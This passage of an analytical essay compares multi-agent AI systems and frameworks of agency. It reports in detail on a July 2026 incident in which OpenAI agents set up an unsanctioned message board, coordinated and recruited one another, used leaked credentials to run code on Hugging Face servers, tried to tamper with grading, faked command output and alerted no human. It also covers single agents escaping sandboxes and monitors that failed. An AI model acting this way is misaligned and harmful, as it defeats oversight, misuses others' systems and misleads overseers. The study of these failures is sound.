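The best evidence on how agents handle obstacles comes from runs in which Samway and colleagues let agents message each other. The workers' most common question was where to find the original program after a build had overwritten it, and Sol leads pointed them to a second copy mentioned in the task description. Asking is a sensible but mild way around an obstacle, because the lead already had the answer. Sol leads answered 74% of their workers' questions, while leads with Luna workers answered at most 20%. The behavior of the workers who got no reply would be more revealing.

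There is more evidence that systems stop too early. Under minimal instructions, leads that kept working while their workers ran often used partial results or ended the task before the workers had finished. These teams scored about six points lower than teams whose leads had to wait. Telling the lead to collect every report eliminated the difference. The Decoder notes that in long projects spread over several sessions, later sessions sometimes declare the task complete too soon. Cursor found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, while GPT-5.2 models stayed focused longer.

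This suggests that written subgoals are fragile, although it doesn't test cancellation, because no one had withdrawn a task. When a lead ends the task, the workers' assignments immediately lose their purpose, even if they are still in the plan.

The clearest sign of conflict is Cursor's report that planners blocked each other with competing edits even when they knew about one another. Each planner may have been defending its part of the project, or they may have been following separate instructions on the same file, which also leads to collisions if neither agent is told to give way. A count of merge conflicts can't distinguish these explanations. A better test would be to show one planner that the other's version works better and see whether it gives up its own.

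Something similar happened when Anthropic had several instances of Claude build a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Near the end of the project, Claude often broke existing features when it added new ones. It was advancing its local task at the expense of the whole project, but most likely because it hadn't noticed the damage. The researcher in charge added automatic tests and stricter rules to keep new commits from breaking existing code. Switching off those tests to protect a new feature would have been closer to defending a subtask.

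Other observations suggest the opposite. Cursor's agents had learned from working with people in existing code not to touch its core, so Cursor had to explicitly allow them to change code outside their assigned areas and break things on purpose. In one of Wang and colleagues' teams without an appointed leader, an agent agreed to stop its line of work when a teammate told it to, and then waited. On the evidence so far, agents in these systems give up or hand over a subtask fairly readily, so a to-do list describes them better.

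A future swarm could pass the first test without any of its runs being persistent. If a program starts a new worker every time a check fails, the system will keep trying different solutions until one passes, even if each worker would have stopped on its own. The judge in Cursor's browser project worked a little like this, since it decided whether the project was finished. Researchers should repeat the test without the automatic restart. If the agents then drop the task, the persistence came from a loop that a programmer wrote and can remove.

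### The frontier of a tree search

Tree search is a good objection to treating persistence as a sign of agency. A search program keeps a list of partial answers, called the frontier, that later calls may extend after the calls that produced them have ended. In Yao and colleagues' program for the Game of 24, one call might combine two of the numbers and leave 4, 6 and 1. A later call then has to reach 24 with those three. This intermediate aim is a persistent subgoal by the simple definition, because it passes from one call to another, but hardly anyone would call the program more agentic because of it.

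The objection works against persistence alone, but the frontier differs from Cursor's task tree in other respects. The entries on the frontier are alternatives, so only one has to succeed, whereas the tasks in a planner's tree are all required parts of one product, the database.

This difference shows that the two systems do different jobs, but it doesn't make one more of an agent than the other. A theorem prover could keep a list of lemmas, all needed for the final proof, and work through them by a fixed rule. Its subgoals would persist and depend on one another as Cursor's do, but the prover wouldn't have much agency.

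The more important difference is that Cursor's planners can change the aims. In the Game of 24, the developer fixes the target and the rules of the search. Cursor's planners write the subtasks in ordinary language and can decide halfway through that the project needs a new module. Their decisions can also affect more of the later work. An entry on the frontier affects only the calls that extend it and the entries it competes with for a place, while a design document or a line in the field guide can affect every agent that starts later, including agents on unrelated parts of the project.

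A mistaken aim can spread in the same way. If a planner writes that every module must use a certain data format, later workers will build on that decision, and removing the sentence won't undo their code. Cancelling the decision means finding the document, the code that refers to it and any lesson in the field guide that depends on it. Cursor's compiler-checked references should make the code easier to find. In a tree search, by contrast, deleting an entry and its descendants removes the aim completely.

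## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had chosen the attack, unlike the project given to Cursor's swarm, where the planners could rewrite their own subtasks.

Most of the evidence comes from two accounts published in August. One is OpenAI's technical report, which reconstructs the events and their background in training. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and could remove non-public information from what they published.

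### From separate runs to a shared message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI started tens of thousands of runs, each with its own task and sandbox. No orchestrator started them as subagents, and OpenAI meant them to have no contact with one another. The design was therefore closer to repeated sampling than to fan-out, but the isolation failed and the runs communicated.

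Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for other ways to pass. All the sandboxes used the same internal service to download software packages, and late on 8 July one agent found that it could leave short messages there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

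Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the secret text that counted as proof of success. They didn't just submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. The agents spent days looking for ways around this check, but OpenAI wasn't running one, so they could have passed immediately.

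The attack grew out of that search. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them for the other agents. The next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent could run commands there. According to OpenAI, agents executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

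### Coordinators, recruiters and volunteers

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the message board, but with much more of its budget left. The older agent sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The newcomer became the most important coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

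The coordinator organized three main lines of research: replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the record of what agents had done, and tampering with the grading. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so the coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent got permission to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". During the attack itself, other coordinators took over and assigned agents to specialized "lanes".

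The agents also developed rules for shared resources, such as asking the others to hold off or giving them a chance to veto a plan. These rules did not always work well. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead.

However, only about 5% of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify, excluding files, were mainly about coordination. More than half shared information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests. Much of the time, the board worked like the shared logs that Park and colleagues gave their teams, except that nobody had permitted it.

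### Why they attacked

In July, the usual explanation was that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the grader worked. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and record every reason it found.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
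|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail, and the two motives often overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. If it's right, it would help explain why the agents cooperated, because a stolen solution helps only agents with that task, while a way to fool the grader would help every agent on the board.

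In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, which contradicts Fortune's (2026) claim in July that the AI, "just completing a task", didn't know it was hacking. One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, but such objections rarely changed what an agent did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

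The table also shows that a quarter of these agents were at least partly following an assignment or a division of labor, so in one sense they weren't acting independently. But the coordinators had no authority to approve an attack. An individual agent might have just obeyed the latest request in its context, as subagents are supposed to do. The group as a whole was more clearly independent, because its aim came from within the group and no one outside had agreed to it.

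### How much came from training

Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who discounted the swarm's role in the Navier–Stokes result, has said in interviews that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, were distracted by messages from other agents, and seemed to prefer working solo. He called multi-agent behavior "a very difficult thing to train". OpenAI had therefore worked to make its models ready to cooperate.

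OpenAI's report connects this training to the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and multi-agent collaboration, among other things. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The models normally communicate through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found improvised channels, and training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI believes the behavior generalized from training with the official tool, where working together helps.

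The first messages of this kind date from May. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking any other agent to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and started adding their own. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication then stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

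OpenAI had also rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. One agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy. It found a way to reach the copy, submitted an exact duplicate and received a positive reward. OpenAI hadn't meant to reward this, but the reward still made such behavior more likely.

The situation mattered a great deal too. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, which is 22% of them, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved:

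(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Some had reasoning budgets far larger than any in OpenAI's products. If a task can't be done and the budget lasts for days, a model trained to be persistent has many more opportunities to try something forbidden.

Instructions also had a large effect. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the system prompt and surrounding software from its products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had stopped running the research model by 25 July, so this result may come from other models. If it holds for the research model, training had produced a tendency that a different setup could mostly suppress.

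Assigning a percentage to each cause makes little sense, because the causes depended on each other. The same model with solvable tasks might never have looked for the board, and a model that preferred to work alone might have found it and ignored it. A better test would repeat the impossible tasks with two versions of a model that differ only in their multi-agent training. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this, because their investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training. For now, the account of how the habit developed depends on OpenAI's own review.

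### Agents that overstepped alone

Fan-out doesn't seem to be what made these agents act without authorization, because agents working alone do so too. OpenAI's training runs contain several examples. On 8 May, before the first note appeared, an agent working on a spreadsheet task couldn't download the files it needed. It tried to break through the package service to reach the internet and failed. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the page had no setting for this, so the agent took full administrative control of the machine and changed the time directly.

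Those two agents affected only OpenAI's own systems. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file used someone else's Hugging Face access token, which had leaked online. OpenAI's report doesn't link this to any message from another agent. This was much smaller than the July attack, but in both cases an agent used another person's credentials without permission to get something it needed for its task.

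Other companies besides OpenAI are affected. According to The Decoder, METR says that Anthropic has reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Not all of these incidents show what an agent does alone. Wijk and colleagues mention improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents, and refer to a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behavior during cyber testing. Before attributing an incident to a single agent, investigators need to check whether that agent had read anything another agent left behind.

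Fan-out isn't enough to produce independent action either. Anthropic's research subagents mostly search and read. The Navier–Stokes swarm had about eight times as many agents as the message board and sent almost 40 times as many messages, yet OpenAI's description includes no unauthorized action. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody outside OpenAI has published a review of the transcripts, and in July OpenAI took more than a week to notice an attack by its own agents. Still, the account is plausible because the swarm had little opportunity to act on the outside world.

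So running many agents is neither necessary nor sufficient for independent action, but it can still make such action more likely or more harmful. Similarly, smoking causes lung cancer, even though some smokers never get it and some non-smokers do.

### What numbers and messages added

As in repeated sampling, running many agents makes a rare discovery likely even if they can't communicate. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a serious weakness, at least one will find it about 70% of the time. But on average only 1.2 agents will know about it, unless they share a message board, where one discovery can reach them all. A discovery spread this way on 11 July. Before an agent confirmed the first way into Hugging Face's servers, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than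 90% soon joined.

The same arithmetic limits how much a safer prompt can help. If 5% of agents would attack infrastructure and a safer prompt cut that rate a hundredfold, it would fall to 0.05%. In an evaluation with 20,000 agents, about ten would still attack infrastructure, and any of them could post its method where the others would find it.

Division of labor let the group learn things that no single agent could. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never observe the grader running. Some agents arranged for information about the grader to reach the board after their own runs had ended, and the others learned part of the command that started the grader. More time wouldn't have helped a lone agent, because another agent had to be running to read the result.

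It is less clear whether the cooperation helped overall. By 13 July, the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the grader, and a lone agent would have passed if it had submitted the secret text without worrying about the imagined check. Information spread quickly on the board, but so did the false belief in this check, much as wrong answers spread in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates.

The group's aims could also outlast the agents that set them. After the coordinator handed over, the new agent tried different methods to reach the same goal, which is much closer to a persistent subgoal than anything in Cursor's experiment. But the attack depended on a few agents. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Activity dropped sharply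 afterward, although some agents carried on.

A week later, on 19 July, agents using a different internal model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package service. Erasing the messages might not have been enough to stop agents from resuming this kind of activity. OpenAI had switched to a clean copy of the service, without the old notes, on 6 July, but agents had started a new board by 8 July. They may have rediscovered the method independently, but the research model had been trained while the earlier board was in use, so part of the habit was probably in its weights.

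### Harder to oversee

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. On 27 June, after an alert, staff traced suspicious activity to agents using the package service as a message board. The on-call team advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. Its report says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

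These were partly ordinary security failures that a single agent could also have exploited. But a group is harder to detect, because each alert shows only a small part of the activity. If one agent leaves a note and another reads it, the two events may look like minor oddities until someone connects them and sees the danger.

Even afterward, there was too much material for people to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, often with subagents that had subagents of their own, and estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. The analysis came to well over a thousand pages and contained errors. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken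 part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it was misleading them.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable. About 7% contained faked output from at least one command, and these commands were apparently all small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic grader. The investigators found little sign that they wanted to deceive people, but a false record can also mislead people who read it.

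None of the agents alerted a person. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would was above 99.9%. Only three to six of the roughly 1,300 transcripts show an agent considering it. Some agents thought reporting wasn't their task or saw no way to do it, and some reported problems to the message board instead.

### One policy or many agents

The missing alarms point to a real objection to the word "swarm", which is that almost all of these agents were copies of one model. In reinforcement learning terms, they shared a policy, the rule that determines how likely a system is to take each action in each situation. On this view, the 700 agents attacking Hugging Face were one policy producing the same kind of choice 700 times. Calling them a swarm suggests a crowd of separate minds and makes the attack sound more sinister than it was. Axios' *OpenAI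 says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face, before anyone knew the source, attributed the intrusion to a single autonomous agent system.

The objection is right that the number of agents exaggerates the number of separate judgments. If the choices of n agents have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

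independent choices. With 700 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, this is about ten. A group of copies can therefore have great capacity for work and very little variety in its judgment, which may be why none of them called for help.

But having the same policy doesn't make the runs independent samples. In repeated sampling, agent i's action aᵢ is drawn from π(aᵢ | xᵢ), where π is the policy and xᵢ is the agent's task and history. On the message board, it was drawn from π(aᵢ | xᵢ, mᵢ), where mᵢ is the set of messages the agent had read, most of them written by other copies. With these shared messages, one agent's action can change what hundreds of others do.

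Participation in the attack shows how large the difference can be. If 500 agents each had an independent 20% chance of joining, about 100 would join, with a standard deviation of about nine. It would be practically impossible for 450 to join. Participation actually jumped to more than 90% after one agent found an opening and another confirmed it on the board. Most copies would never have found the opening by themselves, though defenders of the single-policy view may be right that any copy that did would have joined.

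Different messages and histories also led copies to take different roles, and sometimes to restrain each other. One agent discovered that it could send email from a compromised account. It considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent or a veto. The agent that had found the first way into Hugging Face's servers vetoed the idea, replying that it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The first agent didn't send the email.

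## Which features make delegation more agentic

The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages, organized themselves, ran commands on another company's servers and passed their aims on to later runs. Because they had all of these features, this attack alone isn't enough to tell which ones mattered. The other cases had only some of them, so comparing the cases helps to separate the features' effects.

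| Case | Communication | Self-chosen structure | Tools that read | Tools that change things | Persistent subgoals | Independent action | Matched budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed question answering | In most designs | Very little | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's research system | Reports to the lead | Yes, within guidelines | Web, private files | Saved notes only | A saved plan | None reported | No |
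| Countdown model | Reports to the parent | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Reports to the orchestrator | Yes | Web | Files, in one example | Within one request | None reported | No |
| Teams with a shared log or forum | Between all members | Partly | Shared workspace | Own sandbox | Rarely | None reported | Roughly |
| Navier–Stokes swarm | Within groups | Mostly people's choice | Stored copy of the internet | Running code | Ideas passed on in prompts | None reported | No |
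| Coding swarms | Reports, shared documents | Yes | Manuals, original program | Project code | Written tasks | None reported | Nearly, in one test |
| Hugging Face attack | Unsanctioned board | Yes | Yes | Yes, including outside servers | Yes, across handovers | Yes | No |

The Countdown model chose how to divide its work without any tools, so a model can choose its own structure without having any power to act. Every case involved some communication, but independent action appears in only one row. Independent action requires tools that change things, but it doesn't require a team, since some of OpenAI's agents overstepped while working alone.

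The fairest comparisons come from cases where agents could do the least, because researchers match budgets to compare scores, and this is easiest on tasks with a checkable answer. An experiment on agency could give 100 isolated runs and 100 communicating runs the same tokens and tools, and count unauthorized actions as well as correct answers.

### Accounts of agency

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, notes that no definition of an AI agent is widely accepted. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) lists the attributes that 21 scholarly works give to agentic AI, including the ability to coordinate with other agents. If coordination counts by itself, a team of debating models with no tools is more agentic than a single run with access to a bank account. Spawning subagents would then add agency by definition, so accounts that rely on other features are more useful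 here.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without being told exactly how.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if someone designed or trained it for a particular measurable objective.
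- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Letting the model choose how to divide a task among subagents increases underspecification, because the developer no longer decides this. Subgoals that persist between runs make long-term planning easier, because a later run can build on an earlier decision. Giving subagents tools that can change things makes the system's impact more direct. Drawing more samples has none of these effects.

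*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks a system can handle). Autonomy, rated from 0 to 5, means acting without outside direction. That direction usually comes from people, but it can also come from another AI system. A subagent that follows an orchestrator's instructions may therefore have little autonomy, while the team as a whole has a great deal.

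Goal complexity also runs from 0 to 5. A system reaches level 3 when it can break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly, and level 4 when it has to balance and order many difficult subgoals. The Countdown model might reach level 3 and Cursor's planners level 4. A single run that plans its work in a chain of thought could reach the same levels, so this dimension doesn't distinguish delegation from careful reasoning.

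Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score it by combining how much a system can change its environment with the kind of environment it is. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people who interpret its output or act on it.

| Causal impact | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
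| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The same model can be much more agentic with some tools and surroundings than with others, so tool access matters more than the number of subagents.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency instead of a scale. An agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

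Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on ice. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

choosing left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

If an experimenter swaps the two cheese probabilities, going left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns about the swap and starts going left passes the test. A device that always goes right fails it, although it did just as well as the mouse before the swap.

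The equivalent test for an orchestrator would change what happens when it starts a subagent. Researchers could make the subagents unreliable, tell the orchestrator, and see whether it starts doing the work itself. This would distinguish a model that delegates because it expects a benefit from one that delegates out of habit.

### The same system, different verdicts

The accounts disagree most clearly about systems that only read. Chan and colleagues use a literature review as their example of increasing agency. A person using a search engine chooses the queries and reads the papers, while a more agentic system takes only the topic and does the searching itself. Anthropic's research system does roughly that. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give every observation-only system an efficacy of 0, and write that an entity unable to influence an environment isn't an agent. But if people act on the system's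 report, its environment could count as mediated, and its efficacy might rise to 2.

They also differ on machines that repeat one job. Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are autonomous but have no agency, because they work only within the factory and affect only what their operators intended. On the efficacy scale, the same robots would score at least 3, since they move physical objects without help.

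The three accounts also disagree, less obviously, about best-of-n. Suppose a program draws 100 attempts at fixing a bug, runs each against a test suite and keeps one that passes. If a new version of the programming language breaks some of the fixes, those fixes will fail the tests and the program will select a different one. Because its choice adapts to a change in what its outputs do, the program arguably meets the criterion that Kenton and colleagues propose. But it isn't more agentic by the other two accounts, because it has no more impact and makes no more plans than a single attempt does. If it used a fixed scorer that only read the code, it would fail Kenton and colleagues' criterion too.

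For Kenton and colleagues, whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on whether its training is considered part of the system. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if the heater started to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. They therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which no longer change after training. This probably applies to the Countdown model too. It learned in training to start more children because more search helped, and would probably have learned to start fewer if they had done harm. After training, the small model has little ability to notice such a change. A large language model is harder to classify because its weights are also fixed, but it can read about a change and respond to it.

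The Hugging Face agents seem to have adapted in this sense, since most of those on the message board joined the attack only after one of them had confirmed a way in. The efficacy scale fits the attack less well, because a production server is neither simulated nor a physical object, and the agents acted on it without a human intermediary. An intermediate impact would score 4 if the server were treated as a physical environment, because the effects were real and hard to reset, but 2 if it were scored by the sandboxes that OpenAI intended, which would not have reflected the danger.

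People disagree about fan-out partly because they draw the boundary of the system in different places. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring impact by empowerment, an agent's ability to influence its own future inputs through its actions. They expect this to be close to zero for observation-only systems. But a search agent's query determines which page it reads next, and an orchestrator that starts a subagent determines which reports it will receive. Starting a subagent changes the orchestrator's surroundings, but for the user, who sees all the runs as one system, it changes nothing outside that system. An overseer who worries about damage to other people's computers should use the wider boundary, under which the Countdown model only does arithmetic.

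### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* describes another way to separate search from action. A selection process tries options, gets feedback on each and outputs one of them. Trying one option doesn't make another better or worse, and only the final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path. Each decision affects which choices remain, and the missile can't start over.

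Best-of-n is an almost pure case of selection. To see how strong it is, give each possible output a rank *u* between 0 and 1 according to its score. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of *n* has the probability density *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is then

∫₀¹ *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹ · ln(*n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹) d*u* = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

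For *n* = 100, this is ln 100 − 99/100, or about 3.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Restricting the model to the best 2.7% of its outputs would shift the distribution by the same amount. Doubling the samples to 200 adds only about 0.7 nats, because the formula grows with the logarithm of *n*.

Earlier papers often used this formula as the exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely produces the same output twice, but it can be far too high otherwise. If a model has two equally likely outputs and the scorer prefers one, no number of samples can shift the distribution by more than ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. If 5% of attempts pass a test and the scorer distinguishes only passing from failing, the limit is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats.

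The strength of a search is a poor guide to how much a system acts. Best-of-100 is strong optimization, and Beirami and colleagues show that its output can beat a single random sample up to 100/101 (about 99%) of the time. But the 99 rejected answers have no effect on anything outside the computer. An agent that deletes a directory on its first attempt has changed something without doing any selection.

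Tools that affect the outside world can turn selection into control. If a program drafts 100 emails and sends the best, it has selected one. If 100 agents each send an email and the program then keeps the transcript of the most successful, the other 99 emails have still reached people. Repeated sampling remains selection only if each attempt runs in a sandbox that the developer can reset, and affects nothing outside it.

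Selection and control can each contain the other. A chess program uses selection when it searches through thousands of moves, but the search serves control, because the program is playing a game in which it can't take a move back. A search can also contain control, since an efficient search has to choose what to evaluate next, and each evaluation uses up resources it can't recover. Demski calls this controller-style intelligence inside a search. An orchestrator makes such choices when it decides which subagent to start next. This is metareasoning, which the Countdown model learned in a simple form. An orchestrator can control the use of computation in this way without any control over the outside world.

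Demski presents the distinction between selection and control as two clusters of examples, without defining it exactly. Evolution troubles him because he considers it selection, even though it runs in the real world, where every death counts. He also considers whether selection and control are two ways of analyzing a system, so that both could apply to the same one. That seems right for a coding swarm. Selection describes the swarm well while its agents compare designs in separate copies of a project, but control describes it better once they begin to deploy the software.

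### Multiplying the agency of one worker

On one view, fan-out only multiplies the agency a single worker has. The workers' tools and training determine what kind of result they can produce, and adding workers changes its scale. A thousand workers with access to a production server can do much more damage than one, but if they can only return text, they have no more agency than a single worker.

This fits the upper rows of the table well. Debaters without tools are still question-answering systems no matter how many there are, and Anthropic's research subagents mostly do in parallel what one research agent would do. It also explains why overseers should look first at a worker's permissions. If one agent would misuse an account, copying that agent is dangerous even if the copies never communicate.

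Subagents can combine their permissions to do things that none of them could do alone. For example, one subagent may be able to read private documents but have no network access, while another can reach the internet but can't read the documents. Neither can publish a document alone, but if they can exchange messages, the first can send the text to the second, which can upload it. An orchestrator could also pass the text along by accident if it includes the first subagent's report in the second's prompt.

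In the Hugging Face attack, messages drew in agents that would never have found the opening alone, but a veto on the board also stopped one agent from going further. So multiplication gives a good first estimate for isolated workers, but the estimate can be too low or too high once they communicate.

### Aims that belong to the group

A group might also have aims that its members lack. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* compares groups with AI systems and treats both as non-human, goal-directed agents that can affect the social world. His earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit examines how organizations can act as agents in their own right.

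A standard kind of example in that literature shows how a group's decision can differ from what most of its members would decide. Suppose three agents have to decide whether to release a program, and they agree to release it only if it passes its tests and the license allows it.

| | Passes its tests | License allows it | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
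| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group holds the program back if it votes on the release itself, but if it votes on the two conditions and applies the agreed rule, it releases the program even though two of the three agents oppose this. An orchestrator could get the same result by asking one set of subagents about each condition and combining their answers. Predicting what a team will do therefore requires knowing its procedure as well as what its members would do.

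Making a decision as a group does not amount to having an aim, and a group agent in the fuller sense would also keep its aims as members come and go. The July message board showed some of this continuity, since work continued when one coordinator handed over to another. Recruiters also persuaded agents to try experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, which is hard to explain if each agent was only trying to pass its own test.

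However, the evidence supports a loosely organized group of agents who share an aim better than it supports a group with an aim of its own. Nearly all the agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled already shared the group's main aim of learning about the grader, and few mentioned helping the group. The recruiters also looked for agents with little left to lose. Activity dropped sharply once the leading coordinators stopped, whereas a robust organization would have replaced them.

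List also asks whether such entities could bear responsibility for their actions. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility away from people. Their position is easier to defend for the July attack, because OpenAI chose the training, the tasks and the budgets, and had warnings before the attack began.

### Bounded tasks and fixed budgets

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a collection of capable AI systems needn't form a single agent. He describes AI systems as services, such as translation or engineering design. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he said that they do something someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". One service can call on others without any of them pursuing a broad goal of its own.

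Drexler thinks strong optimization can make such systems safer. A race car can't carry a load of passengers, and a bus will never set a land speed record, because improving each for its own task removes abilities that the task doesn't need. He expects the same for AI when objectives have limits in space, time and scope, and when the system pays a cost for the resources it uses and for unintended effects. One could write the value of an action *a* as

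*V*(*a*) = *B*(*a*) − *λR*(*a*) − *μE*(*a*),

where *B* is the benefit for the task, *R* the resources used and *E* the unintended effects. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much the last two cost.

Suppose an agent has an impossible task, and an attack would give it a 10% chance of a passing grade. If passing is worth 1, the attack has an expected benefit of 0.10. If the attack uses resources worth 0.02 and its side effects count for nothing, its net value is 0.08, so it is better than giving up, which is worth 0. If the side effects count for −0.50, the net value falls to −0.42, and giving up is much better.

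Several of the cases fit Drexler's account. Closed question answering and a research agent that produces a report and stops are both bounded services. The Navier–Stokes run also fits, despite its size, because people chose the problem and steered the work.

The Hugging Face agents' tasks were also described as bounded, but their budgets were very large and their sandboxes leaked. The case didn't meet Drexler's conditions, so it doesn't refute his claim that bounded services needn't form an agent. It does show that describing a task as bounded helps little if nothing enforces the limits.

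The attack also exposes a gap in Drexler's reassurance that a trained service might perform unknown tasks, but not ones that are both costly and irrelevant to external objectives. The attack used a great deal of computation, but it was relevant because the agents were trying to pass a test. Removing irrelevant activity doesn't remove harmful activity that serves the objective. Preventing that harm depends on the cost of unintended effects, which is the hardest term to measure. Resource costs can be incomplete too. Kimi K2.5's step limit, for example, counted only the slowest subagent in each group.

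Drexler's advice about boundaries is more practical. A component can't pass on information it doesn't have, whatever code or private language it uses with the others. A developer can apply this to subagents by withholding passwords and private files from runs that don't need them. Drexler doesn't claim that services are always safe, and he writes that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behavior need further study.

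### A search that returns an agent

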